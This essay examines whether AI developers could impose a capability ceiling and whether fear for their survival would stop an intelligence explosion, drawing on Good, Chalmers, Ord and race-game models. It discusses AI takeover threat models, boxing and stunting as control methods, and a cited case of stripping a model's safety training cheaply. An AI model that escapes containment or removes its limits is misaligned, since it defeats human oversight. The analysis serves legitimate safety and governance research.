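# Could the creators of AI impose a ceiling on its abilities, and would that prevent a singularity?

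## The singularity and the argument that builders would prevent it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which artificial intelligence (AI) takes over designing AI, each generation of systems builds a more able one, and machines become far more capable than humans. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the 1950s. Most objections question whether it is possible, perhaps because machines cannot think or because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Another objection is that people would choose to prevent it. Anyone who could build a machine able to outwit and kill its makers has a strong reason not to build it, so, according to this objection, builders will keep AI below the dangerous level and the singularity will never come. Whether the objection succeeds depends on which step of the argument for a singularity it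 disputes.

### Good's argument

In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, and finds a more specific mechanism in a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965) later introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

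An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it were obedient enough to explain how people could control it. Later quotations often omit this condition.

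Good opens the paper with the claim that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He saw the wish to survive as a reason to hurry, which is a problem for the argument that the same wish would lead builders to stop. It could lead a builder to do either, depending on whether they fear the machine more than the troubles it might cure.

Writers now call the process recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. The "self" can mislead, because a machine in Good's argument can build a better successor without altering itself. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, deny that present systems improve themselves in this way. They point out that a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour, stay frozen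 while people use it, and that every improvement still happens in a loop that humans start. Frozen parameters don't rule out recursive self-improvement if the gains appear in successors. The human role matters more, since people who must start each round can also decline to, and the argument from survival relies on that possibility. Still, a loop with people in it can speed up from one round to the next, so their presence does not by itself rule out an explosion.

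### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument as explicit premises about three grades of system. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Chalmers argues that AI will exist before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

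Chalmers defends each step separately. He supports the first by observing that the brain appears to be a machine, which engineers could in time copy closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The step to AI+ relies on methods that people can extend. If they reach human level through machine learning, they can get a better system by improving the learning algorithm or continuing the training. The step to superintelligence is Good's argument put as an induction. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by a certain ratio, and every system in the line can make a successor that beats it by at least the same ratio. Intelligence then eventually exceeds any given level. If each generation improves on its maker by 10 per cent, for instance, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations.

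The argument for a singularity depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He finds it plausible but has no proof of it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries on the paper, he regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on the thesis.

Two details of the induction matter for whether a ceiling could stop it. First, a system well below human level overall would start the induction if it could design a better system, although Chalmers thinks it unclear whether any such system will exist. Second, the induction works with any ability, not only intelligence, if having more of that ability makes a system better at building systems that have it. Chalmers's example is programming. A limit on general intelligence could therefore fail to restrict the ability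 that drives the induction.

All the premises carry the qualification "absent defeaters". The paper defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. If intelligence much above the human level is impossible in nature, the conclusion is false, but not because of a defeater. An audience member at one of Chalmers's talks, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, took the qualification more broadly to mean absent anything that may get in the way, which would leave the conclusion nearly empty.

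### What could stand in the way

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles arise if no ability amplifies itself in the required way. This could happen because intelligence has an upper limit near ours, because people fall short of the take-off point (the level at which a system can create one more able than itself), or because returns diminish. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these. If a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then to 2.5 per cent and so on, ability never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Thorstad (2022) also focuses on growth, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis needs scientifically implausible assumptions about it, though Thorstad counts the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell among the hypothesis's defenders.

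Correlation obstacles arise if one ability explodes but few others improve with it. Programs might keep getting better at writing programs without getting better at science or war. Chalmers leaves open how far abilities are correlated, but suspects they are correlated enough to make an explosion interesting.

There is a manifestation obstacle when the capacity exists but nobody uses it. Chalmers divides these obstacles into situational defeaters, such as a global war or an energy shortage, and motivational defeaters, which include disinclination and active prevention. Motivational defeaters can affect humans, and also AI+ systems that would rather not build successors.

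The argument that builders will limit AI to survive is a motivational defeater. Its defender can accept Good's whole mechanism and claim only that people will not start it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but he gave no probability and added that it is "far from obvious that there will be defeaters". He also doubted that prevention by legal, financial or military means could succeed indefinitely.

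Chalmers reports a related argument from one of his commentators, the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Prinz supposed that we are probably simulated beings with superintelligent creators, and suggested that those creators would destroy us before we reached AI++ and threatened them. Like the AI builders in the survival argument, they would act from self-preservation, but they would destroy their creation instead of limiting it. Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably run most of their simulations unobserved and could guard against leaks, so they would have little to fear. An AI developer could make the same reply. Builders who are motivated by survival will stop only if they feel threatened, so those who trust their safeguards may carry on.

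### The argument from survival

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Builders expect AI above some level of ability to threaten their survival.
2. They will therefore choose to keep AI below that level.
3. They are able to keep it there.
4. The limit binds every capable builder for as long as needed.
5. Systems below the limit cannot bring about superintelligence anyway.

If all five premises are true, there will be no superintelligence and so no singularity. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. The figures are only illustrative, but premises that are each plausible can easily be improbable together. Refuting the argument would not show that a singularity will happen, because the structural and correlation obstacles would remain.

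The list contains two different levels of ability: the level at which AI begins to frighten its builders and the take-off point. The argument works only if AI reaches the frightening level first. An AI that programs tirelessly but has no gift for strategy or persuasion could look harmless and still be able to design a better AI. In that case, builders who kept AI below the level they considered dangerous would pass the take-off point without noticing.

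Premise 4 is the most demanding. Chalmers allows that a single AI+ might be enough for a singularity if it is the first one created and greatly values creating still greater systems. Cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, agreed in a discussion with him that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power built it first. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would monitor and block further attempts to create AI+. Chalmers objected that such a system is harder to build than an ordinary one of the same level, so an ordinary system one level higher will probably exist by the time the nanny is ready. He conceded that enormous coordination might avoid this, but doubted that it was feasible.

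Chalmers also considered systems with deliberately limited capacities, such as one that answers questions but has no goals of its own. He accepted that any explosion involving them would be limited too, and saw some case for building them first. But he thought this would probably be unstable in the long run, because somebody would eventually build systems with capacities like ours, if only by emulating brains. This weakens premise 4 more than premises 3 and 5, because the limited systems might keep to their limits while another builder makes a system without them.

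### Three senses of "singularity"

What a ceiling would have to prevent depends on what "singularity" means. In the strictest sense that Chalmers describes, speed and intelligence grow to infinity in a finite time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, illustrated this in 1996. If AI designers double computing speed every two years of their own working time, the doublings take two calendar years, then one year, then six months, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Accepted physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, so a natural limit prevents this kind of singularity whatever the builders choose to do.

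Chalmers calls Good's intelligence explosion, with or without a divergence to infinity, the core sense of "singularity". The word has that meaning here unless qualified, and the argument from survival makes most sense as an argument against a singularity of this kind.

In its loosest sense, a singularity is any technological change that accelerates until its consequences become unpredictable. Some executives who said in 2026 that the singularity had begun, or nearly had, were using the term in roughly this sense. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*), has described a gradual transformation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Semafor that he takes the term to mean "the era that we're in". When Jack Clark of Anthropic said "The singularity is here" in an October lecture, his meaning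 was closer to Good's, because he described a loop in which AI speeds up discoveries that in turn make better AI possible (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*).

A ceiling below the take-off point would prevent an intelligence explosion but might not prevent very rapid change. In his reply to the commentators, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He argues that speed and numbers alone could bring AI very close to superintelligence, even if its algorithms were near their limits. He was discussing natural limits, but the argument also applies to an imposed ceiling, a maximum that builders could exceed but choose, or have, to accept. Builders might cap the ability of each system but keep running it faster and in more copies. I doubt this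 would keep them safe, because a million fast copies of a human-level researcher could threaten them as much as a single superintelligence would.

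## What a ceiling on AI capability could mean

An imposed ceiling depends on what people decide, whereas a natural limit comes from physics, mathematics, a shortage of data or diminishing returns. If every builder tried as hard as possible to go higher, only a natural limit would stop them. The argument from survival requires an imposed ceiling, since a natural limit would hold even if builders had no fear.

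### Natural limits

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes six kinds of limit at which the intelligence of AI might stop rising:

- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose games that are stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
- Resources. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
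- Hardware. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- Algorithms. The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other program running on the same computers.
- Training data. The available data lack much of what people know but cannot put into words, so a very intelligent system might never learn certain skills.
- Earlier stalls. Weaknesses in the AI that starts the process could halt it before it reaches any of the other limits.

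Ord points out that an intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, although writers on the subject often assume it would reach them. The hardware and algorithm limits apply only while developers keep using silicon chips and neural networks, so a government could impose a ceiling by banning research into alternatives, though lifting the ban would remove it.

The speed of self-improvement may also have a natural limit. Ord thinks the generation time, which is how long one round takes, cannot fall to zero. Designing a new technology for making chips can take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a similar point with a simulation in which agents make progress by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents choose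 better hypotheses, but each test takes the same time for everyone. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time with slow tests and 9.4 with fast ones, though this result mostly reflects Luuk's assumption that slow tests take 100 times as long. Luuk also accepts that trial and error can go much faster in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research.

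*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists many of the further limits known from computer science. Physics limits any computer's speed and energy efficiency. Checkers has already been solved, so greater intelligence could not improve on the solution, and some mathematical problems have no general solution at all. Yampolskiy argues that for certain other problems, only more hardware will produce better answers.

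Yampolskiy also lists obstacles to programs improving themselves. Rice's theorem rules out a general test that could tell, for every possible program, whether it has a property such as being very intelligent. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent and sufficiently expressive formal system cannot prove its own soundness, which makes it hard for a program to prove that a modified version of itself will keep the same goals. The No Free Lunch theorems imply that a search through all possible minds would be hopeless without some information to narrow it down. Small errors could build up over the generations. A system might also be too complex to understand itself, much as a squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works.

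Most of these obstacles restrict proof or exhaustive search, whereas AI developers usually build a system and test it on a sample of tasks. Yampolskiy accepts that Rice's theorem is less of a problem for programs designed with a specific goal. He also argues informally that an agent able to produce a more intelligent one must already be as capable as its product, which is hard to reconcile with chess programs that beat their programmers. He concludes that upper limits exist but are probably very far above us, so a system that approached them would still look superintelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, adds that natural processes usually slow down long before growth becomes infinite, but that nobody knows when AI research would do so. Natural limits are therefore unlikely to substitute for an imposed ceiling.

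### Could an imposed ceiling be fundamental?

A ceiling would have to be permanent to rule out a singularity. The simplest kind, a legal prohibition, lasts only until a government repeals it, and some supporters want it to end eventually. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), an article on AI and legal personality, reports that about 68,000 people signed the Statement on Superintelligence in late 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. If those conditions were met, superintelligence could be developed without defeating the prohibition's purpose.

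Developers could instead train a limit into a model. The limit would remain if the law changed, but further training might remove it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with published parameters, for less than $200 of computing. Even a limit that nobody could remove would not restrict models built without it.

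Restricting the inputs that every model needs would affect more builders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to limit the computation used in training, track AI chips and restrict some research. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, describes a similar scheme that would move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes AI generally more capable or makes it easier to spread training across many sites. Without the research restrictions, builders could learn to do more with the permitted chips or to train models at sites that inspectors don't monitor.

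People could remove any of these ceilings, unlike a physical limit such as the speed of light. A government can repeal a law, a small team may be able to retrain a model, and a country that leaves an agreement can build its own data centres. A ceiling's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is for different actors to remove.

### What a ceiling can bind

Proposals for limiting AI restrict different things, and each leaves something else free to grow.

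| What the restriction binds | Example of a rule | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| A system's own ability | No system may program better than the best humans | The number and speed of permitted systems |
| The ability of what a system may build | No AI may help design a model more able than itself | Models that people design without such help |
| The speed of improvement | Ability may rise only by a set amount each month | Ability, given enough time |
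| The inputs | No training run may exceed a set amount of computation | Ability gained through better algorithms |
| The range of tasks | A medical system may not write software | Ability at the permitted tasks |
| The users who get access | Only approved organisations may use the system | The ability of the system they use |

Nick Bostrom calls limiting a system's own ability "stunting". According to *superintelligence 13 capability control methods*, a discussion guide to his book on the forum LessWrong, he thought it hard to find a level at which AI would be useful but unable to improve itself beyond human control. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a more specific ceiling, a maximum "agency level" that, like an emission standard, would set a limit above which further development or deployment is prohibited. The possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement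 that Ord mentions include monthly speed limits and compulsory pauses at set levels of capability. Yampolskiy would ideally program a system to improve itself up to a certain level and then wait for instructions, though he leaves open whether anyone could pause the process.

Restricting access to a system does not lower its ability, nor does containing it by isolating it or limiting its actions. EA Forum's *Capability control method* lists both stunting and "boxing", a form of containment, among the ways to restrict what an AI can do. But a boxed system keeps abilities that a stunted one never had, and could use them if the box fails. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which sets out how developers can argue that a system is safe, contrasts a system that could do serious harm but is prevented from doing so with one that could not do serious harm however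 people modified or used it. To show that the first is safe, a developer must also show that nobody will steal its parameters or alter it to bypass the restriction. The paper counts training a model to refuse harmful requests as an internal limit, but the model may still be able to do what it refuses to do.

Containment may nevertheless be a better way to prevent harm. Luuk argues that an AI's effect on the world depends on its knowledge and available actions as well as its intelligence, and that governments should concentrate on restricting knowledge and actions. In his digital simulation, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required authorisation. If AI research required similar authorisation, the delays would limit how fast AI could improve itself. If the requirement covered only activities such as bank transfers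 and the use of laboratory equipment, the system could still help its owners design a more able successor.

### Four test cases

A rule against superhuman systems would ban a chess engine that beats every human but can do nothing else. Banning it would make nobody safer, and playing chess better doesn't help the engine build a better engine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties and regards systems with all three as the hardest to control. It gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver but poses a negligible risk of loss of control because it can do little else. A ceiling on the range of tasks a system can do would allow both the car and the chess engine. It would not be enough by itself, because a narrow system could still start an intelligence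 explosion if its one permitted task were AI research.

If a company ran a million copies of an AI researcher no more able than a good human one, each copy would comply with a ceiling set at human level, but the group might exceed it. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and they consider large collectives of AI agents one possible route to it. They estimate that effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run about 10 billion copies for every one they can run today. A limit on training would not stop them, and the scheme in *The Closing Window* would let people continue to run existing models unless those models became catastrophically dangerous. A ceiling on what the group can do would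 also have to cover the computation used to run models.

Toh and Jain propose two limits on AI systems. Their "Capability Boundary" marks a level above which nobody should build or deploy a system, while their "Accessibility Boundary" determines who can use one. Only the Capability Boundary is a ceiling. If a company builds a very capable model and keeps it for its own staff, it has restricted access without imposing a ceiling. Its researchers, who are the people most likely to use the model to design its successor, can still do so.

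A two-year pause in training more capable models would be a temporary ceiling, and its effect would depend on what else stopped. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment in hardware 2.5 times and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. If all three kept growing during the pause, developers would end it with about a hundred times as much effective compute and might quickly make up the lost time. A pause that also stopped research and chip production would delay them for longer. Either kind of pause could postpone a singularity, but would not prevent one unless people used the time to agree on something more lasting.

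### Measuring capability

A rule such as "no higher than X" needs a way to decide which systems are above X. Ord points out that researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence to measure. Yampolskiy describes a related difficulty, which he calls the "multidimensionality of optimization". A change that makes a system better at chess may make it worse at poker, and it is unclear whether the new version is more intelligent. Averaging the scores does not solve the problem. If one system scores 90 out of 100 at designing AI and 10 at everything else, and another scores 50 at both, their equally weighted averages are the same, but the first is far more likely to start an intelligence explosion.

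Test scores also may not measure the ability to learn. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who regards intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, a system with poor scores could be more intelligent than one with excellent scores if it learned much faster from the same data. Such a system could be below a ceiling when tested and exceed it soon after.

People who agree on how to rank AI systems might still disagree on how far apart the systems are. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. An engine that gains 400 points a year makes steady progress on this scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent increase tenfold every year. Ord uses chess to show that the same progress can be linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another. This is a serious problem for a limit on the speed of progress,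 but less of a problem for a fixed ceiling, because "no higher than 3,000 Elo" excludes the same engines whichever scale a regulator prefers.

One widely used measure of AI capability is the length of task a model can handle, rather than an abstract score. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord compares this "time horizon" to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite if the machine never fails. A model could reach an infinite time horizon by becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, yet still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. A regulator also could not currently use METR's test to enforce a ceiling of 40 hours, because its longest tasks take a person 16 hours.

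Toh and Jain judge AI systems on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where they are used, and their purpose and safety record, rather than on a single scale. Each criterion indicates a tier, and the highest tier determines how strictly access is controlled. A ceiling could similarly set a separate maximum for each ability that matters. Regulators would have to know in advance which abilities those are, and they would need a good test of skill at AI research to prevent an intelligence explosion.

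Training computation is easier to measure, and developers can estimate it before training begins, but Toh and Jain warn that the relationship between computation and capability changes as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, after two years a developer can achieve with the permitted computation what once took nine times as much. A fixed limit on computation would therefore allow capability to keep rising, even if every developer obeyed it.

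## Would developers limit AI to protect themselves?

Someone has to want a ceiling before anyone can enforce one. According to premises 1 and 2 of the argument from survival, AI's builders will want one because they expect AI above some level to threaten their lives. The step from expecting this threat to wanting a ceiling needs support, because people often do things they believe might kill them. They may think the reward is worth the risk, or that others will expose them to the same risk anyway.

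### Fear as a reason to stop

A factory owner who pollutes a river can avoid the harm by living upstream, but an AI developer that caused human extinction could not escape it. Its staff would therefore have a selfish reason to avoid causing it, even without a law or a sense of duty. Hardly anyone would switch on a system that was certain to kill them. The harder case is a system that would probably make its developers rich but might kill them.

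The computer scientist Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, wrote in an essay for Wired (2000) that he feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves out of control. He rejected escape into space and defensive shields as solutions. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

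Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States did this out of self-interest, because the weapons would take enormous effort to invent but would be easy to copy, so developing them would have meant arming rogue states and terrorists. An AI developer could reason the same way about a model that is expensive to train and cheap to copy. The comparison is weaker when it comes to commercial reward, since Joy expected the new technologies to be far more commercial than weapons.

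He did not trust the survival instinct to be enough. He wrote that individuals clearly have one, but that humanity did not behave as if it did during the nuclear arms race. Before the first atomic test, a calculation by the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and the physicists went ahead. They knew of a specific way their work could kill everyone, and that possibility alone did not stop them. But they took it seriously enough to check, so a much higher figure might have stopped them.

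The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990) that work on brain-like computers would create the main political issue of the 21st century. His later paper *The Artilect War* describes three sides. "Cosmists" want to build godlike machines, "Cyborgs" want to become them, and "Terrans" oppose building them because they might exterminate humanity. In this forecast, robots get cleverer every year, people ask whether to limit machine intelligence, political parties form around the answer, and the dispute ends in a war that kills billions. The Terrans try to stop the Cosmists, by killing them if necessary. If de Garis is right, fear of extinction will create demand for a ceiling, but from people other than the builders.

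De Garis also asked audiences at his talks whether humanity should build such machines despite the risk that they might wipe it out. The votes usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60. He gives no counts, and people who attend a talk on godlike machines don't represent the public. Still, roughly half of them voted to go ahead just after hearing how the machines could cause human extinction, and a ceiling fails even if a much smaller share of the people able to build the machines would make the same choice.

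His own career is a counterexample to premise 2. He was directing a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain while he was predicting the war. In 2000 he said he would die peacefully in his bed but that he "truly fear[ed]" for his grandchildren. A builder who expects the danger to arrive after his own death has no survival motive to limit AI. Only concern for other people could restrain him, and the argument was supposed to work without relying on that concern.

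The argument might apply better to a creator with no competitors. Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objects that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, a singularity would already have happened and produced the beings who simulate us, and they would destroy us before we could threaten them. Chalmers thought that such creators would have little to fear from us.

Prinz's argument also supports premise 2 less than it seems to. The creators in it are superintelligent, so unless they evolved naturally, somebody built them or their ancestors and did not stop before a singularity occurred. In that case, the argument assumes a past singularity and cannot show that fear always prevents one.

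### Reasons to build anyway

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) claims that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also argues that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would leave it less able than a machine without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous one.

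Vinge's argument about competition works better for automation in general than for the last step before superintelligence. If every government were certain that the next machine would kill everyone, none would expect to gain by getting it first. His conclusion therefore holds only if builders think they have a fair chance of surviving.

His essay does give a reason why they might. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers who caused it, because they would be adjusting a system whose earlier versions had done nothing remarkable. He also thought that superhuman intelligence could come from computer networks, or from closer links between people and computers, and that developers in those fields mostly did not recognise what they were working towards. This is an objection to premise 1, because developers who see no danger in their next step have no reason to hold back, however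 much they want to live.

According to Chalmers, the cadets and staff at West Point who expected the American government not to prevent AI+ reasoned that it would be risky for the United States, but that a Chinese AI+, say, would be far riskier. He adds that one might even expect an arms race once governments understood the consequences. This reasoning makes sense if the main danger is what a hostile country would do with its AI. If the danger is that the system escapes everyone's control, an American one is no safer for Americans than a Chinese one, unless its builders are more careful. A conversation with a visiting academic is also weak evidence of what a government would do. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might reason similarly, and might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

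Some people accept that the danger is large and still oppose stopping. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered Joy within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000), where he argues that the technologies are inevitable and recommends ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Joy reports that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which still allows for a very large risk. Joy also describes Kurzweil's hope of becoming nearly immortal through robotics. For someone who expects to die of old age without advanced technology, the wish to survive can be a reason to build it sooner.

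### A two-developer example

A small example shows when fear is enough. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both hold back, each gets 50. If one races alone, it gets 100 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 50. Any racing, by one developer or both, carries a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and costs each side L, including a side that held back. One developer's expected payoffs are:

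| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 50 | −0.1L |
| Developer races | 90 − 0.1L | 45 − 0.1L |

Suppose the rival holds back. Racing brings the prize of 100 nine times in ten and the loss L one time in ten, which averages 90 − 0.1L. Holding back brings 50, which is better only if L is more than 400, or four times the prize. Many people would refuse a one-in-ten chance of death for any amount of money, so a person's L could easily be above 400. A company that counts only its future profits might have a much smaller L, and so might a minister who thinks defeat by a rival would be almost as bad as extinction.

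If the rival races, holding back gives −0.1L and racing gives 45 − 0.1L. The loss is the same either way, so racing is better by 45 however large L is. A developer could value its survival at a million times the prize and still race, because holding back would not make it any safer.

If L is below 400, each developer therefore does best by racing, whatever the rival does. Both race and each expects less than 45, although each could have expected 50 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If L is above 400, both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

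The size of L still matters when a developer is unsure whether its rival will hold back. With L at 1,000, holding back is better if the chance that the rival will do the same is more than about 43 per cent. With L at 10,000, a chance of about 4.5 per cent is enough. A more fearful developer needs less confidence that its rival will hold back, but it always needs some.

The result changes if a second racer adds risk. Suppose two racers together create a 20 per cent risk. Against a racing rival, a developer expects 40 − 0.2L from racing and −0.1L from holding back, so holding back is better once L exceeds 400. Above 400, holding back is also better against a cautious rival, so neither developer races.

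Which version is more realistic depends on how the catastrophe would happen. If two projects each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing it, the combined risk would be 19 per cent. If only the first system finished could cause it, a second project might add no risk, or might add risk only by making the winner hurry.

### Racing to the Precipice

Developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

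Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than a win by an equally careful rival. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), and no team can then do better by changing its own safety level alone. If μ is at least en, every team chooses total safety.

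Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
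| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Information can also increase the risk. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that learns its closest rival is just behind takes risks to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength don't have these reasons to take risks.

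In this model, a team that fears extinction far more than defeat has low enmity (e), because a rival's success is almost as good as its own when compared with disaster. With the payoffs of the two-developer example, e equals 100/(100 + L), so an L of 400 gives an e of 0.2. For two teams that know each other's capability, the chance of disaster then falls from 42 per cent to about 10 per cent. Fear of extinction therefore reduces the risk a great deal, but a leader with a close rival still cuts corners on safety.

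Two of the model's assumptions favour restraint. All the teams agree on how much danger remains at a given level of safety, and every team suffers in a disaster. The model also leaves out things that could help, such as one team paying another to slow down or the public having a say. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging, and that agreements could then move them away from the dangerous equilibrium.

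### Who bears the catastrophe

Later models differ most in whom the catastrophe hurts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the idea that a big enough disaster would deter anyone from deploying AI too early. In its model the catastrophe harms every developer equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares waiting with deploying, just as L cancels when a developer responds to a racing rival. The harm cancels only if waiting does not protect the developer. In the two-developer example, waiting does offer protection if the rival would also have waited, or if a second racer adds risk. The result is therefore a serious problem for premise 2 when developers are sure that somebody else will go ahead, and a smaller one when they are not.

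*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which only the winner is in danger. In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe development always yields more in that round. The race lasts nine rounds on average, after which the winner may suffer a setback, with a risk that rises with its unsafe choices. If the catastrophe in the two-developer example also struck only the winner, a developer facing a racing rival would expect 45 − 0.05L from racing and 0 from holding back, so holding back would be better once L exceeded 900. A danger that threatens only the winner can therefore deter a developer that a danger to everyone would not, because the developer can avoid it by holding back.

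*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race or observe a moratorium. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W, the winner's advantage, plays the role of enmity. Racing has a safety level of 0.85, so if a disaster is worth nothing, even a racer certain of winning can expect no more than 0.85. Two evenly matched states that both pause expect 1 − W/2 each, so neither can gain by breaking the moratorium if W is below 0.3. A state with only a one-in-five chance of winning under the moratorium has less to lose by breaking it, so W must be below about 0.19 to guarantee that it can't gain by doing so. In this model, self-interest can support a ceiling, most reliably when the winner's advantage is small and neither state is far behind.

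*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from a full pause to maximum speed. A safety threshold, which might represent progress in alignment research, rises at a steady rate, slower than maximum speed. When the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm that stayed within the threshold would have a ceiling that rose as safety improved.

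Faster progress on safety, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing over racing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as development can. Under a further condition on how heavily the firms discount future profits, if two firms start at the threshold, the only equilibrium is for both to race forever.

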